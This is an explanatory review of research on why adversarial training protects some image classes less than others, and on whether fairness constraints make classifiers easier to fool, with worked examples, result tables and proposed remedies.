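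## Why does adversarial training protect some classes better than others?

Adversarial training makes a model much more robust on some classes than on others, and the classes that gain the least robustness usually lose the most clean accuracy. This happens even when every class has the same number of training examples. The poorly protected classes tend to be the ones that were already hardest to classify, because their examples vary a lot or resemble those of another class. Several methods help the worst class, but they often reduce average accuracy slightly. Nearly all the experiments compare classes, so it is much less clear whether adversarial training also widens gaps between groups of people.

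### Cats and cars

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training at a radius of 8/255. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who proposed DP-SGD-F.) The table shows the four classes with the highest robust error after adversarial training and the two with the lowest. Robust error is the share of images the model gets wrong under attack.

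| Class | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, ordinary | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 100% | 74.7% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 100% | 68.4% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

The attack fooled the ordinary model on every image. The adversarially trained model withstood it on 66% of cars but only 17% of cats. The gap between the two classes' error rates on unattacked images also grew, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with a larger network, on SVHN, and with randomised smoothing.

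Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, emphasise that the gap between classes exists before adversarial training. Accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below average in their ordinary CIFAR-10 model and about 30 points below in the adversarially trained one. Xu and colleagues' figures also show a gap in their ordinary model, although they call its classes similar. Clean error on cats was already six times as high as on cars, and adversarial training roughly tripled both error rates.

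Benz and colleagues compared several network designs, optimisers and learning-rate schedules, and the same classes did badly each time. They concluded that the cause lies mainly in the data, particularly in classes that look alike. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracy in their CIFAR-10 models, which mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. In CIFAR-100, which sorts its 100 classes into 20 families such as "people" and "reptiles", most errors confused classes in the same family.

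*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) supports this explanation with an experiment on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training on the full dataset, robust error on the worst class was 81%. Removing birds, cats, deer and dogs and repeating the training lowered the worst-class error to 49%, while removing four easy classes instead left it at 81%. Both reduced datasets had six classes, so having fewer labels can't explain the difference.

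The hard classes may also have less privacy, since Song and colleagues' membership inference attack on a robust CIFAR-10 model was much more accurate for cats and deer than for cars.

### How the boundary moves

Lower average accuracy could by itself widen the gaps between classes, but Xu and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show that adversarial training can favour one class even when average accuracy barely changes. The model has two equally common classes, and the examples in one are more spread out.

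Suppose each example is a single number. Class A follows a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and class B follows one centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier labels everything above a boundary A and the rest B. The boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.78, closer to B's centre than to A's, because A's examples are more spread out.

If an attacker can move any example by up to 1, the attacker lowers examples of A and raises examples of B. The robust classifier then faces the same problem with the centres at 2 and −2. Its best boundary is at −0.34, which is closer to A than before.

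| | Boundary at −0.78 (ordinary) | Boundary at −0.34 (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, A (spread out) | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Clean error, B (compact) | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Robust error, A | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| Robust error, B | 11.0% | 4.8% |

The boundary moves because the same attack does more damage to the compact class, B. A shift of 1 is one standard deviation for B but half of one for A, so moving the boundary away from B prevents more errors than it causes. Adversarial training achieves its goal of lowering average robust error, which falls from 9.6% to 8.5%, but A becomes easier to fool than under ordinary training. Average clean error rises by less than half a percentage point, while the gap in clean error between the classes more than doubles.

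In general, if the centres are at η and −η, the compact class has standard deviation σ and the other has Kσ, then the ordinary boundary is at −g(η), where

g(η) = η · (K² + 1)/(K² − 1) − K · √[4η²/(K² − 1)² + 2σ² · ln K/(K² − 1)].

Adversarial training with radius r moves the boundary to −g(η − r). Xu and colleagues proved that g rises with η, so any radius smaller than η moves the boundary towards the more spread-out class.

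In the example, clean error fell for the compact class, whereas on CIFAR-10 it rose for every class. Xu and colleagues therefore added many weak features to the example. Each one helps an ordinary classifier a little, but the attacker can reverse it. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, so both classes lose accuracy, and the spread-out class still loses more.

Unequal class sizes can have a similar effect even if both classes are equally spread out. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*. If both standard deviations are 1 and one class is R times as common as the other, the best ordinary boundary is (ln R)/2η from the midpoint, on the rarer class's side. Adversarial training replaces η with η − r, which pushes the boundary further towards the rarer class.

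Hu and colleagues give an extreme example with four strong features, 48 weak ones and a majority class 7.4 times as large as the minority. The best ordinary classifier misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class. The best robust classifier also misclassifies less than 0.1% of the majority, but it gets half of the minority wrong, even without an attack. This result depends on the shape of the data, since they found that class size plays a different role when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Class imbalance can't explain the gaps on CIFAR-10, where the classes are the same size, but it could widen the gaps in datasets with rare classes.

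### Class weights and attack radii

The simplest remedy is to give the struggling classes more weight in the loss. After each pass over the data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the others by the same amount. With adversarial training, this halved the gap in robust accuracy between the worst class, cats, and the average, from over 30 points to about 15. But average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, while robust accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points. More than half of the narrowing came from the other classes losing robust accuracy, by about 10 points each on average.

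Accuracy on one class means little without accuracy on the rest, because a large enough weight can raise accuracy on any class. In ordinary training, giving cats 100 times the weight of other classes raised accuracy on cats from 84% to 97% but lowered overall accuracy from 93% to 61%, presumably because the model labelled many other animals as cats.

Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), deals separately with two sources of robust error:

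robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly when clean but incorrectly under attack. Cats have the highest clean error on CIFAR-10, but deer have the highest boundary error, at 54%. FRL starts from a robust model and regularly measures both kinds of error on held-out images. If a class's error of either kind exceeds the average by more than a set margin, such as 5 points, FRL raises the weight of that kind of error for that class. Another version responds to high boundary error by training the model on that class with a larger attack radius, up to 16/255.

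| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average clean error | Worst-class clean error | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| FRL, weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| FRL, radii | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| FRL, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

(The worst-class clean error for PGD is a point lower here than in the figures for cats above; the paper gives both.)

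Weights worked best for clean error but did less for boundary error. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on boundary error for deer, boundary error fell but clean error rose. A larger radius reduced boundary error for deer without raising clean error. Using both weights and a larger radius improved the worst class's robust accuracy by 13 points but lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On SVHN, using both also reduced average clean error, from 9.4% to 7.7%.

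### Attack strength for each class

Sun and colleagues question how well FRL works. In their CIFAR-10 runs with the same 5-point margin, it reduced the worst class's robust error only from 81.2% to 80.6%. A 7-point margin reduced it to 76.2%. Both reductions are well short of the 13-point improvement that Xu and colleagues reported with a similar network and attack, so FRL's benefit seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

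Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) instead changes the adversarial examples themselves. Ordinary adversarial training attacks every image for a fixed number of steps, which pushes images from easily fooled classes far past the decision boundary, where they are very hard to learn. BAT stops each attack when the model's prediction changes, and trains on the last version the model classified correctly and the first it classified incorrectly. Altered images also tend to end up in a few classes, and BAT counters this by training the model to spread its confidence evenly over all the labels for images at the boundary.

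| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average clean error | Worst-class clean error | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.4% | 31.4% | 52.9% | 81.2% |
| TRADES | 15.8% | 36.3% | 47.4% | 73.8% |
| BAT | 12.9% | 25.9% | 44.5% | 70.3% |

BAT has the lowest error on all four measures, so here the worst class improves without making the average worse. But the worst class's robust error is still 26 points above average with BAT, compared with 28 points with PGD, so most of its gain in robustness is shared with other classes. BAT is mainly a better form of adversarial training for most classes, whereas FRL reduced the gap between the worst class and the average from 26 points to 17 in Xu and colleagues' results.

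Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), by Wei and co-authors, also adapts the attack strength to each class. It automatically chooses this and other training settings for each class to improve performance on the worst-performing class while preserving average performance.

### Training for the worst class

A developer can also train a model to minimise the highest robust error of any class, as in Li and Liu's worst-class adversarial training (WAT). WAT sets the class weights with a "no-regret" procedure, which updates them each round so that, over time, they do almost as well as the best fixed weights would have done.

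Focusing entirely on one class can be too pessimistic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, propose a compromise, FAAL, which limits how far the weights can move from equality:

minimise over θ the maximum over class weights w of [Σ w_c · (average adversarial loss in class c)], with the distance between w and equal weights at most τ.

If two classes have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, equal weights give an objective of 0.5, and putting all the weight on the worse class gives 0.8. If the limit allows weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the objective is 0.62. With τ = 0, FAAL is the same as ordinary adversarial training when the classes are balanced.

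FAAL is group DRO with classes as the groups, except that Zhang and colleagues limit the weights instead of relying on strong regularisation. They report that two passes over the data are enough to make an existing robust model fairer without lowering its overall clean or robust accuracy, which would take much less computation than retraining. They also argue that most earlier remedies amount to reweighting the classes, with weights chosen by rules of thumb.

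Another approach is to make each class less spread out. In *Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup* (2024), Zhong and Tandon train on blends of two examples from the same class. Blending them equally reduces the class's standard deviation by about 30%. In the two-class example above, this would move the robust boundary from −0.34 to −0.50, part of the way back to −0.78. They report that blending reduced the worst class's robust error on CIFAR-10 from 12.7% to 3.8%. Both figures are so far below the 70% to 83% in the other papers that the task must have been much easier.

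### Recent methods and certified scores

Newer methods consider more than how hard each class is. *DAFA* (2024) sets each class's loss weight and attack radius partly by how closely that class resembles the others. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) optimises the distribution of classes during training, and *FERD* (2025) is designed to pass on robustness evenly across classes when one model learns from another without the original training data.

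Small test sets make progress hard to measure. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the average for the worst 10% of classes. On CIFAR-100, BAT reduced the worst class's robust error from 98% to 94%, a difference of four images.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) measures gaps in robustness between classes without running an attack. For each correctly classified image, it multiplies the gap between the model's confidence in the correct label and in the next most likely one by √(π/2), about 1.25, and uses the result as a certified lower bound on the total change needed to fool the model. Misclassified images score zero. It averages these scores within each class. Cats had the lowest average in 13 of 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, and dogs had the lowest in the other four.

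Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between classes. This is true of the absolute gap, but a relative measure, the Gini coefficient, gives a different result. The coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all classes have the same score and approaches 1 when one class has nearly all of the total score.

| CIFAR-10 model | Average score | Best class | Worst class | Gap | Gini coefficient |
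|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.526 | 0.654 | 0.335 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Largest gap | 0.488 | 0.652 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Smallest gap | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| Highest Gini coefficient | 0.126 | 0.258 | 0.024 | 0.234 | 0.327 |

The model with the smallest gap between classes protects every class poorly. Its best class scores only half as high as the worst class in the model with the highest average score. Across the 17 models, the Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality, mostly falls as the average score rises.

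These scores also depend on a model's confidence, not just its robustness. Two of the models had almost the same accuracy under attack, 74.5% and 75.9%, but average scores of 0.11 and 0.30. More confident models tend to have both higher scores and larger gaps, which may explain part of the correlation. All the models were already robust, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gaps came from adversarial training.

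Average scores are most misleading on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Two of the five models that Shah and colleagues tested there averaged 0.28 and 0.36, but each scored 0.000 on at least one class.

### From classes to people

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) tested whether some demographic groups are easier to attack than others. They estimated each photograph's distance from the model's nearest decision boundary, using two attacks for an upper bound and randomised smoothing for a lower bound. On UTKFace, where the models predicted people's age group, photographs of people labelled Black tended to be closer to a boundary than others in every network tested, and those of people labelled Asian tended to be further away. On Adience, another face dataset, the distances differed little between men and women.

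These models were trained normally, so the results show that groups can differ in robustness but not that adversarial training widens the difference. Part of the difference may also come from clean accuracy. Nanda and colleagues plotted the share of each group that was both correctly classified and beyond a given distance, so a group with more errors gets a lower score even if its correctly classified photographs are equally robust. The models were also less robust on photographs of people aged 40 to 60 than on those of other age groups, so a racial group with more people of that age would look less robust for that reason alone.

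Evidence from tabular data suggests that robust training can sometimes narrow group differences. In one experiment in *Fast & Fair* (2024), robust training at a radius of 0.18 reduced all the measured differences between groups on the training data, while test accuracy fell from about 78% to 73%. At a radius of 0.2, the classifier eventually gave nobody the favourable decision, which satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds but makes the model useless. On the Adult dataset, only half of the comparisons improved.

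The invented lender from the first section shows why class-wise results don't translate directly into results for groups. In both groups, it approved 60% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Half of group 1 would repay, but only a fifth of group 2. Suppose adversarial training raises the error rate in both groups by 20 points for applicants who would repay and by 5 points for those who would default. The overall error rate then rises by 12.5 points in group 1 and 8 points in group 2.

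| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group 1 | 75% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy, group 2 | 84% | 76% |
| Accuracy gap | 9 points | 13.5 points |
| Difference in acceptance rates | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Difference in true-positive or false-positive rates | 0 | 0 |

The same class-wise effect widens the accuracy gap, halves the violation of demographic parity, and leaves equalised odds exactly satisfied. When a group has more members in the badly protected class, the class-wise gap therefore harms that group by some measures but not by others.

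Adversarial training could also protect groups within a class unequally. If one group's faces varied more in the training data or lay closer to a boundary, that group might gain less protection, by the same reasoning as in the two-class model. But the analogy is loose, because moving a boundary helps one class and hurts the other, while two groups with the same true label are on the same side of it and gain or lose together, though not necessarily by the same amount.

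A developer who found such a gap could try to reduce it directly, as Nanda and colleagues did by penalising differences in distance to the decision boundary during training. Constraining ordinary error rates may be riskier, since *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) reports that this can weaken robustness. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) also addresses this tension. To find out whether adversarial training causes the gap, researchers would need to train the same face classifier with and without it, then compare the groups' clean and robust accuracy within each class.

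## Do fairness constraints make a model easier to fool?

Fairness constraints sometimes make a model easier to fool. In image classifiers, penalising differences in loss between classes allowed small input changes to flip more correct predictions. In a study of income prediction that combined adversarial training with a limit on demographic disparity, tighter limits lowered accuracy but gave the attacker no extra advantage. The effect depends on what the constraint equalises and how the developer enforces it, and probably on whether the model also has adversarial training.

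### A penalty for unequal losses

The main evidence that fairness can weaken robustness comes from *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, which first appeared in 2022. The revised version is Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*. (Two of them, Tran and Fioretto, also worked on the formulas for the unequal harm from private training.) They trained models to minimise

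average loss + λ · Σ |average loss in group a − average loss overall|,

where the sum runs over the groups a and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two groups of equal size have average losses of 0.2 and 0.6. The overall average is 0.4, and at λ = 1 the penalty adds another 0.4, for a total of 0.8. A model with a loss of 0.45 in both groups has a total of only 0.45, so training prefers it even though its average loss is higher.

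Tran, Zhu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 on CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST and UTKFace, using three network designs and averaging ten runs for each setting. In every task, the penalty compared the same classes that the models predicted, such as ethnicities or age brackets on UTKFace. The results therefore concern gaps between classes, some of which were also demographic groups.

They attacked the models at several radii, mostly with RFGSM, a one-step gradient attack that starts from a small random change. They also used PGD with a limit on the total change. As λ rose, the gaps between classes narrowed, but clean error and boundary error generally increased. Boundary error is the share of images that the model classified correctly before the attack but not after it. For the ethnicity task, the fair models' boundary error was up to 9% larger than the ordinary model's. This seems to be a relative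 increase, which would raise a boundary error of 30% to about 33%.

### Why a nearer boundary helps an attacker

Tran, Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between examples and the decision boundary. The two-class example from the previous section illustrates their argument. Class A is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 2, class B is centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the most accurate boundary is at −0.78.

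Equal clean errors require a boundary that is the same number of standard deviations from both centres. That boundary is at −1, two standard deviations from each, and both classes then have an error of 2.3%. In general, if the centres are μ_A and μ_B and A's standard deviation is K times B's, the fair boundary is at

μ_B + (μ_A − μ_B)/(K + 1).

To change the model's answer for a member of B at −2.5, an attacker has to raise its value by 1.72 with the ordinary boundary but only 1.5 with the fair one. An attacker who can make a change of 1.6 can therefore fool only the fair classifier with this example. A member of A at 0.5 becomes harder to attack, because its distance from the boundary grows from 1.28 to 1.5. But B's examples are packed more tightly, so moving the boundary towards them puts more examples within reach than it takes out of reach. The table shows the effect of an attacker who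 can move any example by up to 1.

| | Fair boundary (−1) | Ordinary boundary (−0.78) | Robust boundary (−0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, A | 2.3% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Clean error, B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Boundary error, A | 4.4% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Boundary error, B | 13.6% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Average robust error | 11.3% | 9.6% | 8.5% |
| Average distance to boundary | 3.03 | 3.03 | 3.04 |

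Fairness and robustness move the decision boundary in opposite directions. Adversarial training gives up some accuracy on the spread-out class to protect the compact one, whereas equal accuracy requires the reverse. Tran, Zhu and colleagues proved that this holds for any two bell curves with different spreads, as long as the attack radius and the difference in spread are not too large. A weaker fairness penalty moves the boundary only part of the way toward equal accuracy.

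They also proved that the fair boundary has the smallest average distance to the examples of any boundary between the two centres. This is true in the example, but the average distance is less than 0.1% smaller than with the ordinary boundary, while robust error is 1.6 points higher. When the boundary moves towards B, most of A's examples get further from it by the same amount as most of B's get closer, so the average hardly changes. Robust error depends instead on how many examples are just inside the attacker's reach.

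The evidence about distance to the decision boundary in real networks is also indirect. Exact distances are hard to compute, so Tran, Zhu and colleagues measured the gap between the model's two highest confidence scores. This gap shrank sharply as λ rose. But a network can become less confident without its boundary moving, and Tian and colleagues found that fairness methods lower confidence on most training examples. The attacks on the fair models are therefore better evidence than the confidence gaps.

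### Fairness and adversarial training together

*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* also includes models trained for both fairness and robustness on the UTKFace ethnicity task. The objective combined the loss on PGD-altered images with a penalty, weighted by λ, for differences between the groups' losses on clean images. Training with a larger attack radius lowered robust error at every value of λ but raised clean error significantly. A larger λ narrowed the gap between groups and reduced the confidence-based measure of distance to the decision boundary.

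The paper concludes that accuracy, fairness and robustness are hard to achieve together. In its one-dimensional example, no single boundary is best for both fairness and robustness, so it describes achieving both as impossible. A developer can't get the best possible value of each but can still choose a compromise. Adversarial training helped at every λ, which suggests that a fairness penalty doesn't stop it from working.

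### Attacks on fairness

An attacker might want to make a model unfair instead of inaccurate. In one CelebA model, changing the input by at most 0.1 widened the gap in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 3 percentage points to 86. *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) uses this example to argue that a model's fairness should also withstand attack. It found that making a model more resistant to attacks on accuracy can also make it more resistant to attacks on fairness, and vice versa. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a later version, makes the same argument.

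An attack on accuracy pushes each person's score away from the true label. An attack on fairness widens the gap between the groups' average scores by raising every score in the advantaged group (the one with the higher average) and lowering every score in the other.

| Group and true label | Attack on accuracy | Attack on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, positive | Lowers score | Raises score |
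| Advantaged, negative | Raises score | Raises score |
| Disadvantaged, positive | Lowers score | Lowers score |
| Disadvantaged, negative | Raises score | Lowers score |

Attacks on accuracy and attacks on fairness push predictions in the same direction for advantaged people with negative labels and disadvantaged people with positive ones, so a model that resists one attack on these people also resists the other. The two attacks push in opposite directions for everyone else. An attack on fairness can correct mistakes in those cases, for example by getting a wrongly rejected member of the advantaged group accepted.

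Chai and Wang deal with these cases by comparing people across groups. Let x₁ be an advantaged person whom the model correctly accepts, and x₀ a disadvantaged person whom it also correctly accepts. Then

change in x₁'s score under an accuracy attack ≤ change in x₀'s score under a fairness attack + Σ √n · α · K · d(x₁, x₀).

The sum runs over the steps of the attack. Here n is the number of input features, α is the step size, and d is the distance between the two people's altered records at each step. K limits how quickly the gradient of the score can change as the input changes. If x₀ is hard to move and x₁ is similar to x₀, then x₁ must also be hard to move.

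This bound is useful only if the two people are close. With 100 features, K = 0.5 and ten steps of 0.01, the added term is half the distance between them. It is 0.05 at a distance of 0.1, but at a distance of 2 it reaches 1, which makes the bound uninformative because scores only range from 0 to 1. The comparison also requires someone in the other group with the same true label and the same decision. The proof assumes that each attack step is small enough for a straight-line approximation and that the gradient changes smoothly, which isn't strictly true of networks built from the common ReLU units.

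The theorem is weaker in the other direction. For two people whom the model wrongly rejects, one from each group, it limits how much the change in loss under an attack on fairness can differ between them. The limit is tighter if the model's prediction for the disadvantaged person is robust to attacks on accuracy. This makes it plausible that adversarial training protects fairness, but doesn't guarantee it.

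The experiments partly support that conclusion. Chai and Wang trained small networks on four datasets with three kinds of fairness method. One changed the training labels, one added a constraint, and one adjusted the finished model's decisions. None of these methods alone kept the networks fair under attack. Adversarial training against attacks on accuracy helped, and combining it with a fairness method helped more. On the Adult dataset, training against attacks on fairness also made a network more accurate under attacks on accuracy.

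But the protection was very uneven. The table shows the difference in acceptance rates, in percentage points, for networks with both adversarial training and a fairness constraint. The columns give the radius of the attack on fairness.

| Dataset and groups | Training radius | No attack | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.005 | 13 | 49 | 64 | 86 |
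| German credit, sex | 0.01 | 12 | 13 | 30 | 67 |
| CelebA, age | 0.1 | 7 | 11 | 29 | 45 |

Only the Adult model kept the difference between groups small at every radius, but it predicted a high income for few people in either group, which limits how large the difference can become. Many of the other attacks were far larger than the training radius, but an attack of 0.01 on COMPAS, only twice the training radius, still widened the difference from 13 points to 30.

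These results don't contradict those of Tran, Zhu and colleagues, because a fairness constraint can make a model's predictions easier to change even while adversarial training makes its fairness harder to disturb.

### A limit on demographic disparity

The most recent test comes from November 2026. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank trained models on the Adult census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and trained each three times. Training minimised the loss on PGD-altered records subject to

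(average score for men − average score for women)² ≤ τ.

The limit τ = 0.015, for example, allows average scores to differ by about 12 percentage points. The limit applies to scores, so the difference in decisions can be larger. After each pass over the data, the procedure measured the difference in scores and increased the penalty if that difference was still too large.

The attacker could change only six numeric fields, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Every column in the table except clean accuracy shows the network's results under that attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. The gaps are the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points. "Acceptance" means a prediction of high income.

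| Training | Clean balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy under attack | Acceptance gap | True-positive gap | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 | +6.4 | 18.6% |
| PGD, no limit | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 | +9.9 | 3.3% |
| PGD, τ = 0.025 | 76.4% | 73.1% | 14.8 | +1.8 | 3.1% |
| PGD, τ = 0.020 | 75.5% | 72.1% | 12.2 | −3.3 | 3.1% |
| PGD, τ = 0.015 | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 | 3.0% |
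| PGD, τ = 0.010 | 73.0% | 69.9% | 7.3 | −14.3 | 2.8% |
| PGD, τ = 0.005 | 69.9% | 67.0% | 2.9 | −22.5 | 2.5% |

Each tighter limit reduced both the acceptance gap and accuracy under attack. But clean accuracy fell by about the same amount, so the attack lowered the network's accuracy by around 3 points at every limit. The share of correct answers that the attack overturned fell slightly. The fairness limits therefore made these models less accurate without making them easier to fool. Logistic regression followed the same pattern, although at the strictest limit its balanced accuracy under attack was 59.0%, below the 64.1% of an ordinary model.

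Rivas and Frank did not train a model with the disparity limit but without adversarial training. The limit might have made such a model easier to fool than an ordinary one, and adversarial training might have hidden this effect. The attack used in training was also weak, because its ten steps of 0.01 could move a value by at most 0.1 standard deviations. All the results come from one dataset.

Adversarial training alone hardly changed the acceptance gap on clean records, which went from 18.6 to 18.3 points for the network and from 19.0 to 18.5 for logistic regression. Under attack, the gap grew by less than 1 point, compared with about 5 points for the ordinary models. But in logistic regression, the gap in true-positive rates on clean records grew from 12 to 17 points, because the rate fell by 9 points for women and 4 for men. With three runs this is weak evidence of harm, but it shows that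 who is correctly accepted can change even when the acceptance gap barely does.

### When parity reverses equal opportunity

A moderate limit on the acceptance gap brought the network closer to equal opportunity (equal true-positive rates), reducing the true-positive gap from 9.9 points to 1.8. Tighter limits reversed the true-positive gap, and at the strictest limit the rate was 22.5 points higher for women. Results varied by about 5 points between runs, so the limit at which the gap reverses is uncertain.

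The reversal is possible because the groups have different base rates. The published results imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners. As with the invented lender in the first section, a model with the same true-positive and false-positive rates for both groups would therefore accept a larger share of the men than of the women. To close that gap, the model has to reject more of the qualified men, accept more women, or both.

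Rivas and Frank found that most of the change came from rejecting more men. With τ = 0.015, logistic regression's acceptance rate on clean records fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by only 1.0 point for women. The true-positive rate fell from 58% to 42% for men and rose from 40% to 45% for women. They also proved that perfect demographic parity can coexist with any difference in true-positive rates, in either direction.

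### The choice of measure and method

In the one-dimensional example, the fairness constraint conflicts with robustness because it equalises *clean* errors. Equalising *robust* errors instead would put the boundary at −0.67 and give both classes a robust error of 9.1%. The ordinary classifier's robust error averages 9.6%, so this kind of fairness makes the classifier harder to fool. Whether fairness weakens robustness therefore depends on which errors are equalised, even with the same data and attacker.

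The same argument doesn't directly apply to demographic parity, because men and women can both have examples on either side of the boundary. Whether parity lets an attacker change the model's decisions for more people depends on where each group's borderline cases are. Adversarial training's effect on fairness also depends on how fairness is measured, as the acceptance and true-positive gaps in logistic regression show.

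The size of the harm depends partly on the method. Tran, Zhu and colleagues got the same general result when they replaced their penalty with one that gives more weight to groups with high losses, so the harm isn't specific to one formula. But they reduced the harm by capping each example's loss at 1. With an ordinary logistic loss, an example far on the wrong side of the boundary can have a loss of 4, while one just across it has a loss below 1. A few extreme errors can then dominate a group's average, and the penalty moves the boundary a long way to reduce them. With the cap, every misclassified example counts the same. In most of their experiments, the capped loss made the models both fairer and more robust than the usual loss did.

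## Is there a common cause behind these side effects?

No single cause explains all the side effects. The leading candidate is memorisation, a model's dependence on individual training examples. It explains fairly well why adversarial training and fairness constraints can expose training data. It explains the effects of private training less well, because private training reduces memorisation but can still widen gaps between groups and make a model easier to fool. Another theory attributes both of those effects to the strength of each group's features relative to the privacy noise, but there is little evidence for its account of robustness.

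### Overfitting, memorisation and eight factors

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences against one risk affect other risks, and proposed that overfitting and memorisation lie behind the side effects. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. They measure memorisation one example at a time, using a definition from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*:

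memorisation of an example = Pr[correct label, if trained with it] − Pr[correct label, if trained without it].

If models trained on an odd photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it label it correctly 20% of the time, the photograph's memorisation is 0.75. Feldman showed that the average memorisation over a training set equals the overfitting gap, in expectation, when the training data and new data come from the same source. Memorisation and overfitting are therefore close to being one cause measured in two ways, although a training set with a small average can still contain a few heavily memorised examples.

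Duddu and colleagues list eight factors that influence overfitting or memorisation. The table shows most of their links to the methods and risks discussed here. A plus sign means the factor rises with the method's effectiveness or with the risk, and a minus sign means the reverse. "Tail length" is the number of rare classes in the data, and "stable features" are features that still predict the label when the data changes.

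| Factor | Adversarial training | Private training | Fairness constraint | Membership inference | Adversarial examples | Group gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set size | + | | | − | | |
| Tail length | − | − | | + | + | + |
| Reliance on stable features | + | + | + | − | | |
| Smoothness of the loss | + | − | | | − | |
| Difference in outputs, members and non-members | + | − | | + | | |
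| Difference in outputs, groups | | | − | | | + |
| Distance to decision boundary | + | − | − | − | − | |
| Model size | + | − | | + | | |

(The two rows on outputs belong to one factor. The eighth factor, the number of input attributes, matters mainly for attacks that reconstruct data.)

Duddu and colleagues predict a side effect by comparing the signs for the method and the risk. Matching signs suggest that the method increases the risk, and opposite signs suggest that the method reduces it. Private training makes the loss less smooth and brings training examples closer to the decision boundary, and both changes help an attacker who alters inputs. The signs match, so private models should be easier to fool.

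Adversarial training is a harder case. It makes a model's outputs differ more between members and non-members, which helps membership inference. But four of the six factors that the two columns share point towards less leakage, and only two towards more. Duddu and colleagues settle such conflicts by using expert knowledge to choose a dominant factor, which for inference attacks is usually the difference in outputs. This is sensible, because adversarial training can't affect leakage through some of the other factors. For example, it works better with more data, but it doesn't increase the amount of data.

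These derivations are weak evidence for the theory, because Duddu and colleagues took the decisive signs from papers that had already reported the side effects. The method also does not cover two of the best-documented effects, the gaps between groups that private training and adversarial training can cause. Tail length is the only shared factor, and its signs would suggest that both kinds of training narrow the gaps. Duddu and colleagues disregard this because a rare class is not necessarily a demographic group.

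### Two new predictions

A better test is to predict an effect that nobody has measured, then measure it. Duddu and colleagues did this twice, choosing predictions they already had code to test.

One group of researchers predicted that fairness constraints would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from a model's output, because the constraints make outputs for different groups more alike. They trained a network to predict income from ten census attributes, with and without such a constraint, a penalty that stopped a second network from guessing race and sex from the output. An attacker then trained a decoder to reconstruct the ten attributes from the output. The constraint raised the attacker's error from 0.85 to 0.95 and lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 78%. The researchers also expected the benefit to disappear with more attributes, which are harder to reconstruct anyway.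 With 20 or 30 attributes, the constraint made almost no difference.

The prediction was right, but we can conclude little about memorisation from this because the attacker was reconstructing records from a separate dataset, not the model's training data. The fair model's output contained less information about the person.

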